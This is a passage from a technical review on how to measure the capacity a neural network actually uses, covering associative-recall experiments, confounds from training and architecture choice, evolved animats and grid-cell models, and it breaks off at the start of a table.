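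Either way, the result is an upper limit, since no one can try every combination of cuts and a better order of removal might have left a smaller network. The result also depends on whether connections or units are counted. A network might lose 90 percent of its connections and still need all its units, in which case pruning would reduce the number of parameters but not the size of the network's state.

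Researchers can also limit capacity from the start of training. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) describes experiments that cap the rank of a matrix memory during training and vary how many pairs of items it has to store. If performance drops under a cap, that is better evidence that the network needs the extra rank than finding a high effective rank in a finished model. These experiments used small networks, and nobody has tested whether the results hold in larger networks or other architectures.

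### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on which kind of capacity is in question.

| Capacity in question | Suitable measure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in an attention layer or a linear recurrent layer | ESS, compared with TSS | Only a lower bound if the matrix depends on the input |
| Working memory in a nonlinear recurrent network | Interventions on the state, followed over many later steps | Duplicate copies hide each other |
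| Straight-line dimensions of activity | Participation ratio, corrected for sample size and compared with an untrained network | Weak directions may matter |
| Continuous variables in the activity | Intrinsic dimension | Noise raises it, and discrete memory doesn't count |
| Adjustments needed to learn a task | Training in a random subspace | The random starting weights also contribute |
| Parameters that a trained network needs | Pruning without retraining | A better choice of cuts might leave fewer |

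For the 128-unit flip-flop network, a researcher could find the three directions with the most variance, remove all other activity after every step, and let the network run. If the outputs stay correct through many pulses and long stretches of zeros, three dimensions are enough for this network as well as for the task. If not, the researcher can restore the other directions one at a time, from most variance to least, until the outputs are correct again. The resulting count may be too high, because an essential direction with little variance is restored only after all those with more variance, including any that aren't essential.

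## Changing the task while the architecture stays fixed

If a task determines how much capacity a network uses, a more demanding task should raise the used capacity of the same architecture. The increase is guaranteed only when the new task requires more capacity than the network would have used anyway. For example, suppose that 128-unit networks trained on the 3-bit flip-flop use 30 dimensions. The 6-bit version requires at least six, so networks trained on it could also use 30.

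### Recalling pairs from a list

The most detailed evidence comes from a memory task called multi-query associative recall. The network reads a list of key-value pairs and later has to give the values for several of the keys. If the list is "fork 7, lamp 2, boat 9", the answer to "lamp" is 2. Every list has new pairs, so the network can't learn them in advance, and researchers can raise the demand by adding pairs. Parnichkun and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so each value carries up to 13 bits. Storing the values therefore takes up to 104 bits for eight pairs and up to 1,664 bits for 128 pairs. The network also has to store which keys were on the list.

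Linear attention is a simple example of how a state of fixed size can store such a list. The layer turns each key into a list of numbers $k_i$ and each value into another list $v_i$, multiplies the two into a table, and adds up the tables:

$$S = \sum_i k_i v_i^{T}.$$

When a question arrives, the layer turns it into a list $q$ and multiplies it by the state:

$$q^{T} S = \sum_i (q \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

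The number $q \cdot k_i$ measures how well the question matches key $i$. If all the keys are at right angles to one another and $q$ matches only the key for "lamp", every other term is zero and the layer returns the value for "lamp". But if each key has eight numbers, at most eight keys can be at right angles to one another. With more than eight pairs, other values leak into the answer. The network can still pick the right token despite some leakage, but the leakage gets worse as the list of pairs grows. The number of entries in each key is also the layer's theoretically realisable state size (TSS) per channel, so a layer with a TSS of 8 should perform poorly on long lists.

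Parnichkun and colleagues compared four types of layer. In linear attention, stored pairs keep their full strength. In weighted linear attention, the layer multiplies its state at every step by learned factors between 0 and 1, so old pairs fade. Gated linear attention does the same with factors that depend on the current token. The fourth type was ordinary attention, with its growing cache. Each network had two such layers, and the lists had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 pairs in sequences of 64 to 2,048 tokens. The TSS per channel of the three fixed-state types ranged from 8 to 128.

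Across these combinations, effective state-size (ESS) per pair predicted accuracy considerably better than TSS per pair. Part of the correlation is automatic, because adding pairs makes the task harder and also lowers ESS per pair, even if ESS stays the same. But adding pairs lowers TSS per pair in the same way, so the advantage of ESS must come from differences in how much of their state the networks used. When Parnichkun and colleagues didn't divide ESS by the number of pairs, the correlation with accuracy mostly disappeared, since an ESS of 20 may be plenty for eight pairs but far too little for 128.

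This is good evidence that networks need to use more memory to do well on longer lists, but less direct evidence that they do use more, because the comparison mixed networks that solved the task with networks that failed. ESS adjusted for the task was also the better predictor in two other tasks, selective copying and compression.

### Easy tasks and large states

Parnichkun and colleagues also recorded ESS and accuracy every 20,000 training steps. The two rose together when the list was long and the state small, but were less closely linked when the list was short and the state large. A large layer can start out using enough memory for a short list. The network then still has to learn what to store and how to look it up, but it can do that without raising its ESS.

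Training on an easy task may not reveal whether task demand affects ESS. A network could have the same ESS after training on 8 pairs as on 16 because both tasks needed less memory than the network used before training. A longer list or a smaller state would make a better test.

### State saturation and state collapse

Networks failed on long lists for two reasons. One is *state saturation*, in which the layer has too little state for the task and uses nearly all of it, so the ratio of ESS to TSS is close to one. Networks with a TSS of 8 had saturated states and did worse as the number of pairs rose. A larger state would fix this, but more training would not help much.

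In *state collapse*, the layer has enough state to learn at least part of the task but leaves most of that state unused. Parnichkun and colleagues found this at 128 pairs in gated and weighted linear attention, but not in plain linear attention. The layer types used very different shares of their state even though the task and the available state were the same.

The likely cause is that old pairs fade. The model multiplies a stored pair by a factor at every step between it and a later output. With a factor of 0.99, less than a ten-thousandth of the original signal remains after 1,000 steps. The singular values that ESS counts shrink with the signal, so ESS falls as the sequence gets longer. Plain linear attention has no such factors, and its ESS stayed high.

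To test this explanation, Parnichkun and colleagues trained networks on 128 pairs in sequences of 4,096 tokens, with a TSS of 16, and added a penalty that pushed the fading factors towards one. Gated and weighted linear attention did worse than plain linear attention without the penalty, but better with it. Since the penalty didn't increase the available state, a shortage of state can't have caused the original gap.

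Saturation can hide collapse. In networks with small states, all three fixed-state types did badly on 128 pairs, so accuracy alone didn't show that two of them had also left some of their state unused. Their accuracy differed only in networks with large states.

Parnichkun and colleagues found that the entropy-based version of ESS did not detect state collapse, because it does not depend on the overall scale of the singular values. They used the tolerance version instead.

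Starting values can have a similar effect. S6 is the recurrent layer at the core of an architecture called Mamba, which normally adds a convolution, a small filter that mixes each token with the few before it. Without the convolution, S6 didn't learn to recall 128 pairs at any state size from 16 to 256. Parnichkun and colleagues traced this to the layer's starting values, which make each additional number in the state fade faster than the last, so what the extra numbers store is lost almost at once. When they slowed the fading in a hybrid of S6 and gated linear attention, accuracy improved with the same available state.

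### Dimensions and weights in image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers usually ask how many dimensions a representation has. In an early example of the experiment, Janik and Witaszczyk (2020, *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*) trained the same architecture, a 56-layer ResNet, on datasets ranging from coloured handwritten digits to photographs of 100 kinds of object. They then measured the effective dimension of the network's activity by applying the entropy formula to shares of variance.

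In the last block of layers, which has 64 channels, the effective dimension was higher for harder datasets. It also rose when Janik and Witaszczyk cut the images into tiles and rearranged them, which makes the same objects harder to recognise. Most of the datasets had ten classes, and the number of outputs can't explain the differences among these ten-class datasets. It may explain part of the result for the dataset with 100 classes.

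The paper's most informative comparison used one set of photographs twice, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. Random labels follow no pattern, so the network has to memorise the label of each image. Three of the five runs with random labels did this, reaching 94 to 99 percent accuracy on the training images, and they had the highest effective dimension of any networks in the comparison. The other two reached only 24 and 34 percent in the time allowed and had the lowest. All five runs had the same images, the same kind of labels and the same architecture, so the measured dimension depended on how much the network had learned and could not have been predicted from the task alone.

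Another problem is that Janik and Witaszczyk switched off weight decay, a penalty on large weights, only for the random-label runs. Such penalties can favour low-rank solutions, as Qian and Pehlevan found for recurrent networks, so some of the extra dimensions may come from the missing penalty. Random labels also mainly raise the demand on the parameters, which have to store a separate fact about each image, without increasing the number of variables the output needs.

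In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues looked for the effects of task difficulty in the weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell two handwritten digits apart. By a standard measure of image similarity, 0 and 7 were the easiest pair and 7 and 9 the hardest. The networks reached more than 98 percent accuracy on the digit pairs, so differences in performance could do little to confound the comparison.

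Jankowski and colleagues then altered the trained weights in five ways, without retraining:

- removing the smallest weights
- adding random noise to the weights
- flipping the signs of the smallest weights
- shuffling the weights among the connections
- binarising the weights, which replaces each one with +1 or −1 according to its sign

Binarising did little harm to the networks for 0 and 7, but it lowered the accuracy of the networks for 7 and 9 by nearly 50 percentage points, leaving them close to guessing. Across all the digit pairs, the losses from binarising had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses from shuffling weights only between connections with the same sign. The general pattern was similar with 32 or 128 hidden units.

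Small weights caused much of the damage. Binarising makes a tiny weight count as much as a large one, even if its sign is nearly arbitrary. When Jankowski and colleagues removed the smallest weights before binarising, the networks for the hard pair recovered abruptly. At some levels of removal, they did better than unbinarised networks with the same number of connections removed.

These results show that the harder task needs more precisely set weights, which doesn't mean it uses more capacity. Two networks could depend on equally many connections, and the one that separates similar images would still tolerate only smaller errors in its weights. Another of their tests comes closer to measuring used capacity. They kept only the largest singular values of each weight matrix and checked whether the network still worked. Two were enough to tell 0 from 7, but telling 7 from 9 required more.

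Both of these image studies varied difficulty rather than task demand in the strict sense. A harder task may or may not need more internal variables. The questions "7 or 9?" and "0 or 7?" both have one-bit answers, and nobody knows the smallest number of internal variables that would be enough for either.

### Failures that look like memory limits

Accuracy can fall with the number of items for reasons that have little to do with memory. A network that recalls 16 pairs perfectly but gets half of 32 pairs wrong has not necessarily run out of memory somewhere in between.

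People can hold only a few items in working memory at once, and researchers still debate why. *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints* (Sathe, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) studies this question using a transformer with full access to everything it has read. Sathe and colleagues varied only the number of symbols the transformer had to track at once, while controlling for the task's surface complexity. Learning became harder as that number grew, although the transformer never had to discard anything. They suggest that human limits may also have arisen from the difficulty of learning to manage memory. Full access to the past rules out a shortage of storage, but the architecture could still impose other limits, since a transformer has a fixed number of attention heads for reading its cache.

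The bottleneck can also come before memory. *Human-like capacity limits in working memory models result from naturalistic sensory constraints* (Xie, Duan and colleagues, 2023) describes models that receive images and must remember their contents. Models whose sensory part was pretrained on natural images lost accuracy quickly as the number of items rose, much as people do. Models without this constraint did better than people, and making them smaller or adding noise to their processing didn't reproduce the human pattern. If the sensory part passes on a poor description of a crowded image, a larger memory wouldn't improve it.

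Some networks store everything they need but can't look it up. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that networks with a single layer of ordinary attention failed at associative recall, and that making them wider didn't help. One network scored 2 percent, even though its cache held every token. To return the value for "lamp", it has to find the token that came after "lamp", but a single attention layer computes each cache entry from one token, so the entry doesn't record the neighbouring token. Adding a convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens raised accuracy to 99 percent, and using two attention layers also solved the task.

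Okpekpe and Orvieto mainly studied another cause of failure, the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Earlier work had concluded that recurrent models can solve associative recall only if they are about as wide as the sequence is long. In more than 3,000 training runs, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates and nearly perfect within a narrow range, which a coarse search can miss. After a finer search, Mamba solved the task on sequences much longer than its width. Memory still mattered, since wider recurrent models did better. The Hyena architecture also stayed well behind transformers at small widths, even after tuning.

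The same problem affects what looks like a typical capacity curve. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested several recurrent layers with a state of 1,024 numbers. One recalled 8 pairs perfectly, 16 pairs with 97 percent accuracy and 32 pairs with about 52 percent. Boesch and Wee describe this gradual decline as the signature of a capacity limit, but their own checks suggest that most of it had other causes. A higher learning rate raised the accuracy on 32 pairs to 87 percent. Adding a convolution, which adds nothing to the recurrent state, raised it to 98 percent at the original learning rate.

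They also found a more dramatic failure with only four pairs, when distracting tokens follow the list and a single question comes at the end. All the recurrent networks they tested scored about 2 percent, which is chance, whether the sequence had 64, 128 or 256 tokens. A memory that slowly fades should have done better on the shorter sequences, and a memory that holds 32 pairs should have room for four.

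Boesch and Wee then varied the distance between the list and the question during training, so that some questions came soon after the list. They still tested at the full distance. Accuracy rose from 2 percent to 100 percent with the same architecture. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with varied distances, compared with one of ten when the distance stayed fixed, even though the networks in the fixed-distance runs answered several questions per sequence. The networks were tiny, and the study has not yet been peer-reviewed. But a single success proves that the architecture could do the task, so the earlier failure came from training.

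### Confounds that remain

Keeping the architecture fixed rules out differences in available capacity as the reason a network uses more capacity on one task than on another. Other factors still change with the task, and any of them could produce or hide a difference in used capacity.

Harder tasks are often harder to optimise. If researchers choose a learning rate that suits 8 pairs and keep it for 128, they may mistake a training failure for a property of the task. To avoid this, they can tune the learning rate separately at each level of demand, train from several random starts, and report how many runs succeed. Parnichkun and colleagues used a single learning rate for their whole comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the unused state was due to poor tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto reached 98 percent with a one-layer Mamba that had no convolution, a design related to the one that never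 learned in the earlier experiment. However, Boesch and Wee tuned a newer version of Mamba without its convolution and reached only 17 percent on 32 pairs. The three studies used different task settings and network sizes, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Training length matters because used capacity doesn't change steadily. In a 64-pair example from Parnichkun and colleagues, the ESS of all three fixed-state types fell sharply in the first ten epochs, before accuracy had begun to improve, and later rose along with accuracy. The ESS of ordinary attention rose sharply, then fell, and kept falling even after the network had solved the task. They trained every network for 70 epochs, but by then a network on a hard task may be at an earlier stage than one on an easy task. To avoid comparing different stages, researchers can record accuracy and used capacity throughout training and continue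 until both have levelled off.

Unequal final accuracy is a related problem that longer training doesn't always solve. In the random-label experiment, whether training succeeded affected the effective dimension more than any change of dataset did. Researchers can compare networks at equal performance, as Huang and colleagues did by stopping training at a set error, and analyse failed runs separately. But if few runs succeed, the successful ones may not be typical of what training produces. If no run succeeds at the highest demand, there are no successful networks to compare at that level, and the capacity used by the failed ones is weak evidence of what the task requires.

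Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks also tend to strengthen feature learning. Stronger feature learning can raise or lower the capacity a network uses. If a harder task moves a network from the lazy regime into the rich one, the dimensionality of its activity could fall despite the greater demand. To separate the effect of feature learning from that of task demand, researchers can train networks on each version of the task at several strengths of feature learning, then compare those whose representations have moved equally far from their starting point.

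The inputs usually change with the task too. A list of 128 pairs takes 256 tokens and a list of eight takes 16, so the two tasks differ in what the network reads as well as in what it must remember. Handwritten 9s differ from 0s in other ways besides being more similar to 7s. A better design keeps the inputs identical and changes only the required outputs. Turner and Barak did something close to this when they trained networks on the same small memory tasks one at a time or all at once. For associative recall, every list could have 128 pairs, with marks on the 8, 32 or 128 pairs that the questions might be about. This control brings back the problem of optimisation, though, because the network has to learn to ignore the unmarked pairs, and Boesch and Wee's networks failed at a similar task until the training changed.

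Even when networks must be trained on different inputs, their ESS can be measured on the same ones. In gated linear attention and ordinary attention, ESS depends on the text being processed, so a network trained on 8 pairs and one trained on 128 should be measured on the same test sequences. If the difference in ESS disappears, it came from the inputs rather than from what the networks had learned.

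An untrained network provides a baseline for these comparisons, since more varied images may produce more dimensions in any network, trained or not. Janik and Witaszczyk started recording before the first training step, and on the four datasets they followed over time, the effective dimension of the last block rose during training in the plotted runs. Training therefore accounts for at least part of the final dimension on each of these datasets. To find out whether the harder task added more, we would need to compare how far the dimension rose on each task, since the final values include the dimension present before training.

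## When the architecture was shaped by the same tasks

Engineers usually build a wide network when they expect it to handle long lists, and can save money with a narrow one when they expect short lists. Automated architecture search makes a similar choice by trying many designs and keeping those that perform well. Evolution did something comparable for brains. Training, or an animal's learning, then adjusts the connections within an architecture already shaped partly by the task.

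The demands of a task can therefore affect both how much capacity a network has and how much of it training puts to use. If networks built for harder tasks use more capacity, either effect could be the cause. Keeping the architecture fixed while changing the task rules out differences in available capacity, but outside such experiments people often compare networks that different designers built with different tasks in mind.

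### Four networks built to size

Suppose a company trains four networks to remember 2, 4, 8 and 16 items. (The numbers are invented.) Its engineers allow 32 units per item, so the networks are 64, 128, 256 and 512 units wide. After training, each network's outputs depend on a number of directions equal to 10 percent of its width, whatever its task. A researcher who measures used capacity will find about 6, 13, 26 and 51 directions.

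The exact values rise in a straight line with the number of items, at 3.2 directions per item, even though the number of items had no influence on what training did. If the engineers had trained the 512-unit network on two items, it would still have used 51 directions. From the straight line, the researcher might well conclude, wrongly, that training gives each item about three directions.

Measuring more of the company's networks wouldn't reveal the mistake. Write the used capacity $U$ as

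$$U = c\,W^{\alpha} D^{\beta},$$

where $W$ is the width, $D$ is the number of items, $c$ is a constant, and the exponents express how strongly width and items matter. Since the engineers always set $W = 32D$, the measurements follow

$$U = c\,32^{\alpha}\, D^{\alpha + \beta}.$$

We can infer from these networks that $\alpha + \beta = 1$, but not how the total divides between the two exponents. Width alone ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$), the number of items alone ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) and every mixture in between fit perfectly. Adjusting statistically for width doesn't help, because no two networks have the same width but different numbers of items.

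A crossed design solves this by training a network of each width on each number of items. Each table cell gives the number of directions the network would use if only width mattered, then the number it would use if only the number of items mattered.

| Width | 2 items | 4 items | 8 items | 16 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 or 6 | 6 or 13 | 6 or 26 | 6 or 51 |
| 128 | 13 or 6 | 13 or 13 | 13 or 26 | 13 or 51 |
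| 256 | 26 or 6 | 26 or 13 | 26 or 26 | 26 or 51 |
| 512 | 51 or 6 | 51 or 13 | 51 or 26 | 51 or 51 |

The two explanations agree only on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, which contains the four networks the company built, so the other twelve cells can be used to distinguish them.

Real results would be less tidy. If each item needs its own direction, a 64-unit network can't store eight items in six directions, so it must use more than 10 percent of its capacity or fail at the task. The same is true for 16 items at widths of 64 and 128. Demand would therefore raise used capacity in those three cells but nowhere else in the table. An experiment limited to narrow networks could show an effect of demand that would not appear in one limited to wide networks.

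How much the confound matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. The straight line would correctly predict the used capacity of the company's next network, as long as the engineers kept allowing 32 units per item. It would fail for a network built for one task and then trained on another.

### Evolved agents and food-storing birds

In evolution experiments, selection can change the wiring, so the architecture adapts along with the computation. In *Integrated information increases with fitness in the evolution of animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved simulated agents called animats for thousands of generations on a navigation task. Each animat had a small control network, and animats that navigated better had more offspring on average.

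They tracked a quantity called integrated information, or $\Phi$, which measures how far a network's parts depend on one another. Let $X_t$ be the state of the whole network at step $t$ and $P^{(i)}_t$ the state of part $i$. For a network that someone has divided into parts,

$$\Phi = \sum_i H\big(P^{(i)}_t \mid P^{(i)}_{t+1}\big) - H\big(X_t \mid X_{t+1}\big).$$

Here $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty about $A$, in bits, that remains once $B$ is known. The formula uses the division of the network for which the link between the parts is weakest, after adjusting for their size.

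$\Phi$ measures interaction between parts, not the amount of memory. In a network of two switches that exchange their values at every step, the whole next state reveals the whole previous state. But the next value of each switch reveals nothing about its own previous value, which leaves one bit of uncertainty for each. If all states are equally likely, $\Phi$ is two bits. If each switch keeps its value instead, $\Phi$ is zero, though both networks carry two bits forward. Similarly, a flip-flop network with a separate switch for each of three channels would hold three bits and have a $\Phi$ of zero.

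In the navigation experiment, $\Phi$ rose with performance over the animats' line of descent. Edlund and colleagues suggest that $\Phi$ is a better guide to performance than simpler measures when navigation requires memory, and about as good when an animat only reacts to its sensors. But they followed improvement on a single task, so the result doesn't show what happens when the memory demand increases.

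*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes experiments that did make this comparison. The animats had at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements, all of them binary, and they began with no connections. Blocks of two sizes fell towards them one at a time, and they had to catch the small ones and avoid the large ones, which required combining sensor readings from different moments.

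Evolution ran 50 times from independent starting populations, for 60,000 generations each, and 13 runs ended with a perfect solution. Six of the 13 solutions had recurrent connections. The other seven passed signals only forward, which gives them a $\Phi$ of zero. Such a network can still retain information for a few time steps, because a signal takes time to pass through a chain of elements. So perfect performance on a task that required some memory did not show even whether a network had feedback.

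A harder version of the task had four block sizes and needed more internal memory, and the same type of animat evolved more integrated networks for it, with higher $\Phi$. The experimenters hadn't supplied a larger brain, so this is good evidence that memory demand can change structure when the structure is free to adapt. But the result may have depended on the small number of elements. Albantakis points out that a feedforward network could in principle solve any task, given enough elements and updates. With only four hidden elements, reusing them through feedback may have been the only practical way to remember more. An animat with 400 might have evolved long feedforward chains instead.

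The experiment also can't separate the two routes, because mutations changed the connections and the logic of the elements together. A follow-up could separate them by freezing the wiring that evolved for the harder task and letting only the logic evolve again for the easier one. If the networks stayed just as integrated, the inherited wiring would be the cause.

Biologists have drawn similar conclusions about real brains. In 1989, Krebs and colleagues reported that bird families that hide food and retrieve it later have a larger hippocampus, relative to brain and body size, than families that don't. The hippocampus is important for spatial memory, so this looks like task demand producing capacity. Critics such as Bolhuis and Macphail (2001) objected that knowing what a memory is for doesn't reveal the mechanism behind it, and later comparisons gave conflicting results about how strong the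 link with size is. Related species also inherit similar brains along with similar habits, so ten food-storing species from one family may be closer to one observation than to ten. Biologists correct for this by using the family tree to work out how much independent evidence the species provide. Families of neural networks need a similar correction because their members share a basic design and often much of their training data, so a pattern found in a dozen members of one family is much weaker evidence than the same pattern in a dozen unrelated designs.

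### Networks that pay for their size

Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, made the choice of architecture part of training. They started every run with the same oversized image classifier. It had six layers of 48 channels (a channel looks for one kind of feature across the whole image) and could process an image for up to five time steps. Training then minimised

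$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{breadth}} + \lambda_d\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{depth}} + \lambda_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{time}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the classification error and each $\lambda$ is the price of a resource. The breadth cost falls most heavily on the weights of a layer's weakest channels, which encourages the network to concentrate on a few strong ones. The depth cost does the same to the later layers, and the time cost grows as the answer relies more on later steps.

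A channel with small weights could incur little penalty and still carry an important signal, because later parts of the network could amplify it. Butkus and colleagues prevented this by adding noise, which obscures any signal that becomes too weak. After training, they removed the weakest channels without retraining, for as long as the network kept 98 percent of its margin over chance. They counted the remaining channels and layers as in use.

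To compare tasks, they trained networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) under 27 combinations of resource penalties. Under most combinations, the MNIST networks used fewer channels, layers and time steps than the others. All the networks started with the same architecture and faced the same penalties, so the difference did not come from a designer giving the digits a smaller network.

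CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, however, produced networks of similar size, although Tiny ImageNet has 20 times as many classes. This is partly because of how Butkus and colleagues measured error. A network that guesses among $K$ equally common classes has an average error of $\ln K$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes and 5.3 for 200. They divided the error by this number, so that guessing gives an error of 1 on every dataset. Removing a tenth of the guessing error is then worth the same number of channels on both datasets, even though that tenth represents 2.3 times as much information on Tiny ImageNet. Without the division, the Tiny ImageNet networks would probably have grown larger. Both conventions are reasonable, so the comparison of sizes depends on a choice about how many channels a given reduction in error is worth, which the tasks don't determine.

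The ranking of the datasets is also a problem. Butkus and colleagues defined a task's complexity by how badly their own networks did on it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average scores were 0.99 for MNIST, 0.80 for CIFAR-10 and 0.33 for Tiny ImageNet. These scores depend on the networks and the penalties as well as on the task, and another architecture might rank some tasks differently, so they aren't a measure of task demand. The Tiny ImageNet networks also did poorly, so the capacity they used is weak evidence of how much a good solution needs.

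Other differences between the datasets could matter too, such as the number of classes, the kind of images and the number of examples. Butkus and colleagues suggest training on only ten of Tiny ImageNet's classes as one control. In another experiment, they changed the demand more cleanly by covering part of each test image after training. With a fifth of the image hidden, the average time used rose from 2.73 to 2.87 steps, while accuracy fell from 87 to 68 percent. The same trained network therefore used more time on harder inputs, although the increase was small compared with the loss of accuracy.

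Penalties on resource use had much larger effects. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty on breadth from zero to its highest level reduced the average number of channels in use from 33 to 7, and raising the penalty on depth reduced the number of layers from six to two. Accuracy fell at the highest penalties. Among networks with at least 70 percent accuracy, Butkus and colleagues selected the most efficient, meaning those for which no other network in the group used less of one resource without using more of another. These networks still varied widely, using 7 to 40 channels, two to six layers and 1.1 to 4.9 time steps. Someone who knew the task and the accuracy threshold, but not the penalties, could have been wrong about the number of channels by a factor of five.

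### Grid cells and path integration

Researchers in a long dispute about grid cells knew which structure they hoped to find, so their design choices could reflect the expected answer as well as the task. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists have long linked grid cells to path integration, the tracking of position from speed and direction. In a flat arena, this task requires two numbers, so a hexagonal lattice is one of many possible solutions.

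In 2018, two groups reported that artificial networks had developed similar patterns. Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks of 100 units to report a simulated animal's two coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units became active at regularly spaced places. Others responded near walls or in parallel bands, as some neurons in the entorhinal cortex do. The regularly spaced places tended to form a rectangular lattice in a square arena and one closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas real grid cells often fire in a hexagonal pattern even in a square arena.

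Banino and colleagues trained a larger system for navigation and also found units with grid-like activity. These units were in a layer trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switched off many of the layer's units during training. The two results seemed to support a strong form of the inference from task to structure, because networks that had to perform path integration had apparently arrived at the brain's solution without anyone building it in.

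But Cueva and Wei had already found that training a network on path integration wasn't enough to produce grid-like units. Their network developed these units only when they added noise, kept the simulated animal still for much of the time, and penalised squared activity as a stand-in for the energy that neurons consume. They also mention an earlier study in which Kanitscheider and Fiete trained recurrent networks on navigation and reported no grid-like activity. Cueva and Wei interpreted grid-like units as an efficient way to represent space under biological constraints, which is a weaker claim than saying that the task determines the structure.

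Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete raised a more fundamental objection in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained large numbers of networks with different settings and found that the networks almost always learned path integration but almost never developed grid-like units, unless the researchers had chosen and fine-tuned the target outputs in a way that produced them. Even then, the units lacked important properties of real grid cells. In a talk on the work, Schaeffer attributed the published successes more to design choices made after the fact than to anything fundamental about neural circuits. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete explains that relaxing any of the special requirements on the readout usually makes the grid cells disappear, although the networks still solve the task.

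### How a readout can produce a lattice

The target outputs matter because many of these networks had to reproduce the activity of place cells, neurons that each fire around one location, rather than report coordinates. The simplest model of a place cell is a Gaussian, a smooth bump centred on that location. An influential line of models instead used a narrow Gaussian minus a wider one, a "difference of Gaussians" that is positive near the centre and negative in a ring around it. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) traces this line from Dordek and colleagues to Sorscher and colleagues.

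Any such shape is a sum of waves of different lengths. If the two bumps have widths $\sigma_1 < \sigma_2$ and equal volume, the contribution of waves with spatial frequency $k$ (and therefore length $2\pi/k$) is proportional to

$$e^{-\sigma_1^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2 k^2/2}.$$

This is zero for infinitely long waves, fades to nothing for very short ones, and has its maximum in between, at

$$k^2 = \frac{4\,\ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)}{\sigma_2^2 - \sigma_1^2}.$$

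If the wider bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, for example, the strongest waves repeat about every $6.5\,\sigma_1$. A single Gaussian has no such preferred length, because its longest waves are the strongest.

A network that has to produce many difference-of-Gaussians targets through weighted sums does best if its units represent waves near the targets' preferred wavelength. If the units' activity can't fall below zero, the best combination of such waves is a hexagonal lattice. Choosing the two Gaussian widths therefore made a periodic pattern likely and largely set its spacing before the network learned anything about movement.

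If we count the readout as part of the task, then path integration with coordinate outputs and path integration with difference-of-Gaussians outputs are different tasks, and finding grid cells in the second doesn't show that tracking one's position produces them. The flip-flop task had a similar ambiguity, since its minimum number of dimensions depended on having a linear readout.

Sorscher and colleagues answered the criticism, and their critics published two further rebuttals. Dorrell and Whittington don't think the need for fine-tuning rules the models out, because the brain could use the right settings. They see the shape of the targets as a more serious problem. A plain Gaussian fits recorded place cells better than a difference of Gaussians does, and many target shapes that are more realistic don't produce grid cells in these models.

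### Grid-like units without memory

In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) trained a network with no recurrent connections to recognise where it was in a room from a single colour image. The outputs were again the activity of place cells, 256 of them scattered around the room. Units with grid-like activity appeared even though the network had no way to add up past movements. This is evidence against path integration being the reason for grid cells.

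They also trained a recurrent network similar to Banino and colleagues' on path integration and varied the training settings. Hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each update. A higher learning rate produced square patterns. When the place cells covered only part of the room, no clear grid appeared, although the network still reached a very low error.

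Li and colleagues took the memoryless result as a sign that grid codes are useful far beyond path integration. But their other experiments fit at least as well with the view that the output code and training settings determine the pattern. The evidence that their units formed real grids is also less certain than their paper's title suggests. Sorscher and colleagues had warned that the units in Banino and colleagues' network might be no more grid-like than smoothed random noise, and Li and colleagues plotted their units in the same way.

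### What path integration does explain

The review by Dorrell and Whittington still links grid cells to path integration, but through a different feature of the cells. Real grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, and differ only in how far the lattice is shifted. This is an inefficient way to store position, because each cell in the module responds the same way at two places exactly one lattice step apart. Rotating some of the lattices would remove the ambiguity.

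For path integration, however, the arrangement is very convenient. Whichever cell is active, a step north always activates the cell whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal happens to be. Dorrell and Whittington express the requirement as

$$g(x + \Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\, g(x) \quad \text{for every position } x,$$

where $g(x)$ is the activity at position $x$ and $W(\Delta x)$ is a matrix that depends only on the movement. A periodic code along a line meets this requirement easily. If $g(x) = (\cos kx, \sin kx)$, a step of $\Delta x$ rotates the activity by the angle $k\,\Delta x$, regardless of where the step began.

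Models that only have to encode position can also produce hexagonal lattices, but their lattices fall into two groups that differ in orientation by 30 degrees, which doesn't match the recordings. Adding path integration gives the lattices a shared orientation, as in the recordings. On this account, hexagonal patterns in a memoryless network aren't very surprising, and the evidence for path integration is the shared orientation.

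Dorrell and Whittington also worked out the best code under different combinations of conditions, effectively a crossed design. The code either did or didn't have to support path integration, and there were either fewer or more neurons than positions. They also compared two ways of scoring how well the code distinguishes positions. A linear score keeps rising as the representations of two positions move further apart, even if they are already easy to tell apart, while a nonlinear score stops rising once they are far enough apart.

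| Requirement | Few neurons, linear score | Few neurons, nonlinear score | More neurons than positions |
|---|---|---|---|
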